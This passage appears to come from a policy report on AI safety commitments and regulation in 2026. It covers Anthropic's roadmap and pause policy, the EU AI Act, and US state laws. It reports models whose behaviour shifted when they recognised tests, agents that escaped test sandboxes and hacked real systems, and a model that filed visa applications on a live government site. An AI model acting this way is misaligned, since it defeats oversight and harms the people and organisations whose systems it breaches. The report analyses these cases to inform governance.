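Evaluation awareness has also become more common. In a November blog post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators had used interpretability tools to rate how much the model's recognition of a test influenced a substantive choice. They found a clear connection in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that the card gives little or no indication of whether recognizing the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

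Anthropic had tried to answer that question for Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's recognition of tests. Without a similar result for Mythos 5.2, readers know that its good behaviour is less reliable evidence, but not by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

### The roadmap goal that Anthropic retired

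In February 2026, Anthropic set a more modest interpretability target as part of a roadmap goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The constitution is the company's published description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. By 1 October, Anthropic would check its training data against that document and systematically assess its models' alignment. The assessments would use interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company also promised to test its own arguments thoroughly, probably by checking whether the assessments could catch models it had deliberately made misaligned.

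Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old roadmap entries, shows that the company had only moderate confidence in achieving the interpretability parts of the assessment work, but high confidence in achieving the rest.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. In its account of the results, it said it had kept the constitution public and up to date. Interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and all recent system cards included evidence from it. The company had tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It had also checked a representative sample of its training data, but stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

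Anthropic did not say whether interpretability had provided the promised extra signal. The signs of unspoken test awareness suggest that it had, since nobody could have seen them in the model's words or actions. Anthropic fell short in testing the assessments against misaligned models. Those tests matter most for the 2027 goal because they show how often an assessment misses a problem, while interpretability findings in a system card show only the problems the assessment caught.

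Anthropic is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective and says it will publish more. For now, the only dated alignment commitment on its roadmap is to keep the public constitution consistent with the version it uses in training. According to the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to be consistently carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate research.

### What would count as meeting the 2027 goal

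Anthropic does not appear to have said since 2025 whether it still holds the 2027 goal, and Amodei did not define a test for it in his essay. Nobody can count the problems auditors have missed in a real model, so a fair test would need planted problems. An independent team could train different faults into copies of a current frontier model, leave some copies unaltered, and give them all to auditors who don't know which is which.

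"Most" would then mean that the auditors found more than half of the faults. "Reliably" would mean that they did about equally well on different kinds of fault, including ones the model tried to hide, and raised few false alarms. A second group would need to audit the same copies without interpretability tools, because otherwise good results might be due to ordinary behavioural testing. Anthropic's 12% to 15% is far below half, but it comes from a single motive in a small, older model, and the auditors had no access to the data used to plant that motive.

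Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Developers could therefore also test their tools on older models whose faults they now know, to see whether a scan before release would have found them. Mythos 5's conduct in the hacking test would be a good test case, as long as the auditors didn't already know what to look for.

Even success might not be enough to justify releasing a very dangerous system. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the scan never raises a false alarm. If the scan detects 60% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%:

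(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

A scan that detects 99% of faults would lower it to about 0.1%. Both scans detect "most" faults, but they would support very different release decisions.

The results also have to arrive before the developer makes that decision. When Anthropic set the roadmap goal, it warned that it might not finish applying interpretability to a new frontier model until after the model's initial release.

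## Anthropic's promise to have safeguards ready before each capability level

If Anthropic misses its interpretability goal, nothing obliges it to hold a model back. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, the company had made a stricter promise to have safeguards ready before its models reached each level of dangerous capability, and to pause if it did not. It dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and that 11 others followed.

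### How the policy worked

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. They were meant to prevent misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces. For example, a model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Later versions of the policy also had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

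The pause followed from the rule that safeguards had to come first. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures.

Anthropic's plan depended on future breakthroughs, because nobody had designed the safeguards for the higher capability levels. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the fourth level. But unlike OpenAI's Superalignment plan, Anthropic's plan included a fallback and a trigger, which is an observable event chosen in advance that starts the fallback.

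For the trigger to work, Anthropic had to know in advance that its models were approaching a threshold. The first version of the policy called for tests with a margin, to warn the company while its models were still a sixfold scale-up away from the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that, after a year, it found it could not predict such margins with confidence using its methods. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

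Anthropic had also allowed itself exceptions. The first version allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, was much more permissive. Anthropic could weaken its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had passed one of the thresholds or was about to. It would then press the US government to regulate. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

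### What the third level achieved

Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping amateurs build weapons. The best-known safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who had developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, led the later rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He believes the company would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Deploying them then required help from many teams that had other work to do. Engineers had to keep the classifiers fast and cheap, other staff had to help customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and the companies that host Claude had to apply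 the same rules. Because the leadership had publicly committed to the goal, the people responsible for it could insist on getting this help.

Karnofsky is pretty uncertain whether robustness on this one subject deserved so much effort, and he thinks the security results were mixed. Anthropic concentrated on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

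Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it had to stop a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky calls unrealistic in the time available. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a government's control, but on 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but by Karnofsky's account the company could not have met the stricter reading by then. Anthropic therefore had its safeguards ready in time partly because it had narrowed the standard.

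### Why the fourth level looked out of reach

Anthropic's staff generally understood that the next level would require protecting the weights from hackers working for governments. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have that security by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND, a research institute that ranks AI security on five levels, says that nobody can currently achieve the fifth.

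Alignment research was no easier to schedule. Karnofsky thought researchers might come to understand the risks from misaligned superintelligence very well, perhaps because AI greatly sped up their work, or might end up with only an educated guess. He did not think a company could make a commitment that assumed they would succeed.

The urgency that had produced the classifiers was missing this time. Karnofsky said staff could either throw "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slower progress would postpone the deadline. He concluded that a public target motivates people when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic had based these targets on what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them.

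The prospect of a pause also made it harder to assess risk honestly, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could do Anthropic great commercial damage. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of them, or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. The calls were getting harder to make. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

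### Version 3.0

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic issued version 3.0 and removed the language that implied a pause. It kept the third-level safeguards as a firm commitment but turned stricter measures, including security against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic would promote these recommendations but could not promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic promised more openness in place of the pause. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. If it considers the industry's risk high and proceeds partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must describe those rivals and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the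 company, must then approve the report. Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still says it will delay development under one set of conditions. It must have, or soon expect to have, a model that can automate research, and there must be clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. The company says it is also free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

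Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for the change. It repeated this argument in June, when The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported the company's view that a pause by one laboratory would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. According to the policy, a developer that stopped alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind would welcome such a pause as an opportunity.

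Karnofsky doubts that a leading company's decision to stop would alarm governments into acting, because of what he calls the "grey zone". A developer is in the grey zone when it can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince other people that it is high. Anthropic had been in the grey zone on biological weapons since May 2025, and more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this position would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

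The grey zone undermines the original design as well as the pause. In 2023 Karnofsky and others imagined a single threshold, early enough for companies to stop before they did serious harm but late enough for governments to see the danger. If governments see the danger years after companies need to stop, a company that stops on time has to do so without much public support. Karnofsky accepts that a pause by one company might be right in some future situation, but he has very low confidence that anyone could define that situation in advance.

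Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but came to like it better. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a company would face an outcry for breaking a promise to pause but not for publishing a report that admits to high risk and then going ahead. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and in most cases decides what to redact.

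On the other hand, they had never thought it likely that Anthropic would actually pause. If it had kept the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that a company admit what it will not do, and they value Anthropic's reports on its internal models, which no other leading developer explained in this structured way.

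They also suggest modest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. Such a promise would have addressed the problem that hurt OpenAI's Superalignment team. They argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June, Dario Amodei wanted the government to require tests for loss of control and automated research.

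### The roadmap as a record of promises

The roadmap and its archive make the promises of Anthropic unusually easy to check. These are most of the goals it has set since February 2026:

| Goal | Target date | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat outside testers at breaking its own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October |
| Study a highly secure, isolated research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | Broadly achieved, but with little work on physical security |
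| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Report on retention of customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, as the account of interpretability above describes |
| Investigate cyberattacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
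| Complete most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The clearest success is in red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could build a method better than the hundreds of people who compete for rewards in its bug bounty programme. It then tested an automated system on eight of the programme's questions about biological weapons, against three generations of classifiers. Of the 24 combinations, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests ran for weeks or months. The result came well ahead of schedule, but Anthropic still has to fix the weaknesses the system finds. The test also compared the system with bounty hunters, whereas Anthropic set the goal to prepare for teams working for governments.

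The security research went less smoothly. In May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the isolated environment by four and a half months so that it could use the same resources for its general list of security improvements, where it expected a greater benefit. That was a sensible priority, but Anthropic also said that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon.

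Anthropic expected to have met most of its roadmap goals by the time AI could automate the work of top research teams, possibly as soon as early 2027. However, its long list of security improvements is not due until July. Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach, and even meeting all of them would leave its security far below what it recommends to the industry for AI this capable. That recommendation is roughly RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop theft by governments.

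### The threshold in November 2026

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found this statement in an amended filing for the company's stock market listing and could find no separate announcement. A day earlier Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic based the 10 November statement on its overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build.

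Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, they would make two years of progress in one, a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9).

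It is difficult to tell when a capability threshold has been crossed. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

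Anthropic used to define AI R&D-5 as essentially this doubling. Under the old policy, it would therefore have needed to put security against governments in place, pause, or use its escape clause. Under the new policy, it has to pursue its roadmap goals and publish a Risk Report on them that an outside party reviews. Anthropic still promises to delay, but only if it is clearly ahead.

Even so, Anthropic has slowed down somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security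 issues in internal systems, and that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

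These measures are more than some observers expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own and would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, the condition for Anthropic's surviving promise to delay will seldom be met.

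### When the developer pays for its own fallback

The threat of a pause worked best when Anthropic was least likely to have to carry it out. At the third capability level, staff could avoid a pause by building classifiers, so the threat motivated them to do that. At the fourth, they saw no practical way to avoid a pause, and the company changed the policy. A fallback that would hurt a company can therefore look sound for years, because the company can meet the easier deadlines without using it.

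The prospect of having to stop work also affects the judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold. While crossing a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, the company found that its models fell short. Nine months after it removed that consequence, it declared that the threshold for automated research had been met. Its models had improved a great deal in between, so the order of events proves little, but it is what one would expect from Karnofsky's account of the pressure. Letting an outside body decide would reduce that pressure, provided the body, like METR, could see evidence that Anthropic keeps private.

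The November delay shows that a developer will accept some delay without an accident forcing it to. How long it will wait depends on how much ground it can lose in a race, and six weeks is very short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought adequate security might take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would settle the matter. Without such a test, the people who would have to stop must decide whether to do so when they have the most to lose by stopping. They would lose less if the pause also bound their competitors, but no company can arrange that by itself.

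## Regulation in Europe and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic both want binding rules for the whole industry. A plan that relies on such rules works only if a legislature passes a law that could hold back a dangerous system and officials can enforce it by the deadline. By December 2026, the European Union had held a limited power of this kind for four months, and the US Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

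### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a proposal that sorted AI systems by how people use them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, lists social scoring among the banned practices. High-risk uses, which are legal but carry extra duties, include marking exams and sorting job applications. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, when they later negotiated the text.

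| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans take effect |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| Mid-2026 | The EU amends the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the general-purpose duties, with fines |
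| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses apply (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. The Act relied on these standards arriving in time, much as some AI safety plans rely on a future breakthrough. It sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, and the standards are meant to spell out for engineers what these involve. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. According to *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the bodies are still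 writing the rest.

Politics also played a part. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought too much regulation was impeding industrial uses of AI. Some civil society groups saw the amendment as a retreat. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises it, but because she thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and the EU gained time without fixing them.

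The delay matters less for advanced AI than it sounds, because the EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Every company that offers such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

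For the first year, companies had these duties but the Commission could not fine them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a company's model itself, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The power to order a withdrawal covers models on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. A company could therefore use a very capable model internally to build its successor, without offering it in Europe. A regulator would also have to show that a model was too risky, and it has no more reliable way to measure that risk than developers do. The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance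 that standards would. Regulators may be waiting for the same research as everyone else, as with the interpretability scans that Amodei did not want to make mandatory yet.

### California, New York and Illinois

California nearly adopted a stricter law. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo an outside audit every year, and it would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

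Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The new bill drew on advice from a working group Newsom had convened, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill by giving up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

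California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model they release, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. But companies write their own frameworks, and a company that later drops a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, can stay within the law by publishing the new version and its reasons for the change.

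In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law.

RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that both laws shorten the reporting window to 72 hours but define an incident essentially as California's SB 53 does. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act lets officials block a release because they consider a model too dangerous. The two bills that would have made releasing such a model illegal either lost that provision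 or failed.

### Congress and pre-emption

Federal politicians have argued as much about blocking state AI rules as about writing federal ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

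In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If Congress pre-empted the states without a strong federal rule, the country would have less regulation than before. By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

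November's elections may change this. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, though they will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, to pass a law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

### Waiting for a frightening incident

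Many people who expect governments to act in time are counting on a warning incident, an accident bad enough to alarm politicians but small enough to survive. For that to work, someone has to notice the incident and make it public. Officials then have to understand what went wrong, have a remedy they can impose, and impose it before a worse accident happens.

Several security incidents tested this in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health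 insurer.

Governments did not find these incidents through mandatory reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from September, says the public learned of them from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach a month after discovering it, by writing to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

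California's reporting law, SB 53, was in force, but state officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below its threshold. The law covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, for instance, and nobody was hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the narrower coverage a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

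On 29 September, between two and three months after the hack, the White House issued an executive order and an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others promised several layers of controls and audits. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", so presumably no court can enforce it.

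A day later, it emerged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October the agency sent each company more than 50 pages of document demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the most recent step known by early December. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, also reports Anthropic's warning that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models.

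This was the American response with the most legal force, because the FTC can compel evidence. But the agency's authority here covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. It would be hard to charge a company with deception if it openly called its model dangerous, although the FTC could still argue that releasing the model was unfair. If a company uses a model only internally, there are no consumers to mislead.

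In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, which had failed to load. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force answered the next day that every AI company must immediately report such incidents and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the Force's statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

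The force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, ending in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risks and did not discuss any new laws or rules. On 16 October, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents during training. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

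In November, the force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. GovAI had also recommended testing such protections, because companies may report earlier and more candidly if they have less to fear. However, GovAI wanted them combined with independent investigations and mandatory repairs. Without those measures, officials would hear about more failures but still depend on the companies to fix them.

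The Trump administration prefers to enforce safety through lawsuits, but experts doubt that existing law covers an agent that acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main federal hacking statute, for example, requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access. Weil thinks legislators could close such gaps (2026, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*). Even then, damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a large enough disaster would cost more than that.

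Europe moved about as fast as the United States, but it acted under a statute, the AI Act. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the hack, because the Act's definition of a serious incident centres on deaths and on harm to infrastructure, rights and property. The Commission has said the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. The timing was lucky, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only weeks after the hack. A year earlier, the office could have asked questions but not imposed a fine.

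The first part of the theory held up fairly well, since the incidents became public and officials in Europe and the United States paid attention within months. But the remedy had not followed by the end of November. No federal law clearly required an American company even to report a similar breakout, and officials who wanted to stop one still depended largely on the company's cooperation.

The shock may have been too small to prompt a law. Nobody died, and most of the attacks exposed no personal data. A worse accident might well produce a law, but the worse the accident has to be, the closer it comes to the catastrophe itself, and a capable system that was scheming might avoid causing small accidents. Without such an accident, a careful company would still be in Karnofsky's grey zone, unable to convince governments of the danger.

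### When shocks have produced laws

Legislatures can act very fast. New Zealand's parliament voted to ban most semi-automatic weapons 26 days after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. In the United States, President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts five weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002.

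In both cases politicians already knew the remedy but needed the shock to get the votes. Other countries had banned such guns, and Congress had been working on accounting reform since the energy company Enron collapsed the previous December. Some of this groundwork exists for AI. Legislators could revive SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, and several states have offices that receive safety reports. But nobody has a comparable draft of the test that a model would have to pass.

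A hurried law can also regulate the wrong thing. After several dog attacks in 1991, the British Parliament banned certain types of dog within a few months. Animal welfare groups have argued ever since that a dog's breed is a poor guide to whether it will bite. Breed was easy to specify in a law, much as training cost was in SB 1047.

If Congress had rushed through a law in September 2026, it would probably have targeted large companies whose models escape from tests. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, were more concerned about a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. University of Toronto researchers had shown in June that publicly available models could power one. Anyone can run those models, so reporting duties for a handful of frontier developers would not cover them. The rushed law would also have done nothing about an error in a safety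 assessment that everyone believed.

The best argument for the modest laws that already exist is that they require developers to write down their plans, and give officials a way to receive reports and staff who learn to read them. Hoefer argues that governments will deal with AI's harms more easily if everyone works from a shared factual record. GovAI wants to extend these duties to near misses and to models still in training or in internal use, which would have covered the summer's incidents. The extension would make a later, stronger rule better informed, but governments would still have to pass that rule.

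### Years and months

The Act and the state laws took the following time to go from a first proposal to something officials could enforce:

| Law | First proposed | Enforceable | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| EU duties for most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
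| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

The first row starts with a proposal that didn't yet cover general-purpose models, so it somewhat overstates how long the EU took to regulate them. Legislators weakened the laws in the last two rows along the way, and stricter ones might have taken longer.

Developers work much faster. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, released Mythos 5.1 in September, and had Mythos 5.2 by early November. At that rate of about one version every two and a half months, nearly nine versions would appear in the time New York needed.

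Counting model versions exaggerates the difference, because many are small improvements. It is better to compare changes in what the models can do. The RAISE Act has not taken effect yet, and Anthropic has already declared that it has met its threshold for automated research.

Officials who already have a legal power can use it within weeks, so most of the delay comes from creating the power. If a member of the new Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and it moved as fast as New York's, it would take effect in November 2028. That is nearly two years after the earliest date Anthropic gives for automating the work of top research teams.

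## Plans outside AI that counted on technology not yet available

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to meet emissions limits that no car on sale could meet, and about a decade later new cars met most of them. In 2020 governments held back a pandemic while they waited for a vaccine, which arrived within a year. Since the late 2000s, climate policy has also relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air later this century, and so far that is going badly.

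### Removing carbon dioxide later

Governments get much of their advice on cutting emissions from integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, the energy system and the climate. A modeller sets a limit on warming and enters the cost of each technology, and the program looks for the cheapest way to stay within the limit. Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people emit, so the limit works like a budget. Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, put the budget at no more than 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015 for a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, or about 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time.

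If people can remove carbon dioxide later, they can emit more now. For this removal, the models rely mostly on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which power stations burn plants, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. The plants took that carbon from the air as they grew, so the process should remove more than it emits. In some scenarios, BECCS removed 1,000 Gt or more of carbon dioxide over the century, which roughly doubled the carbon budget.

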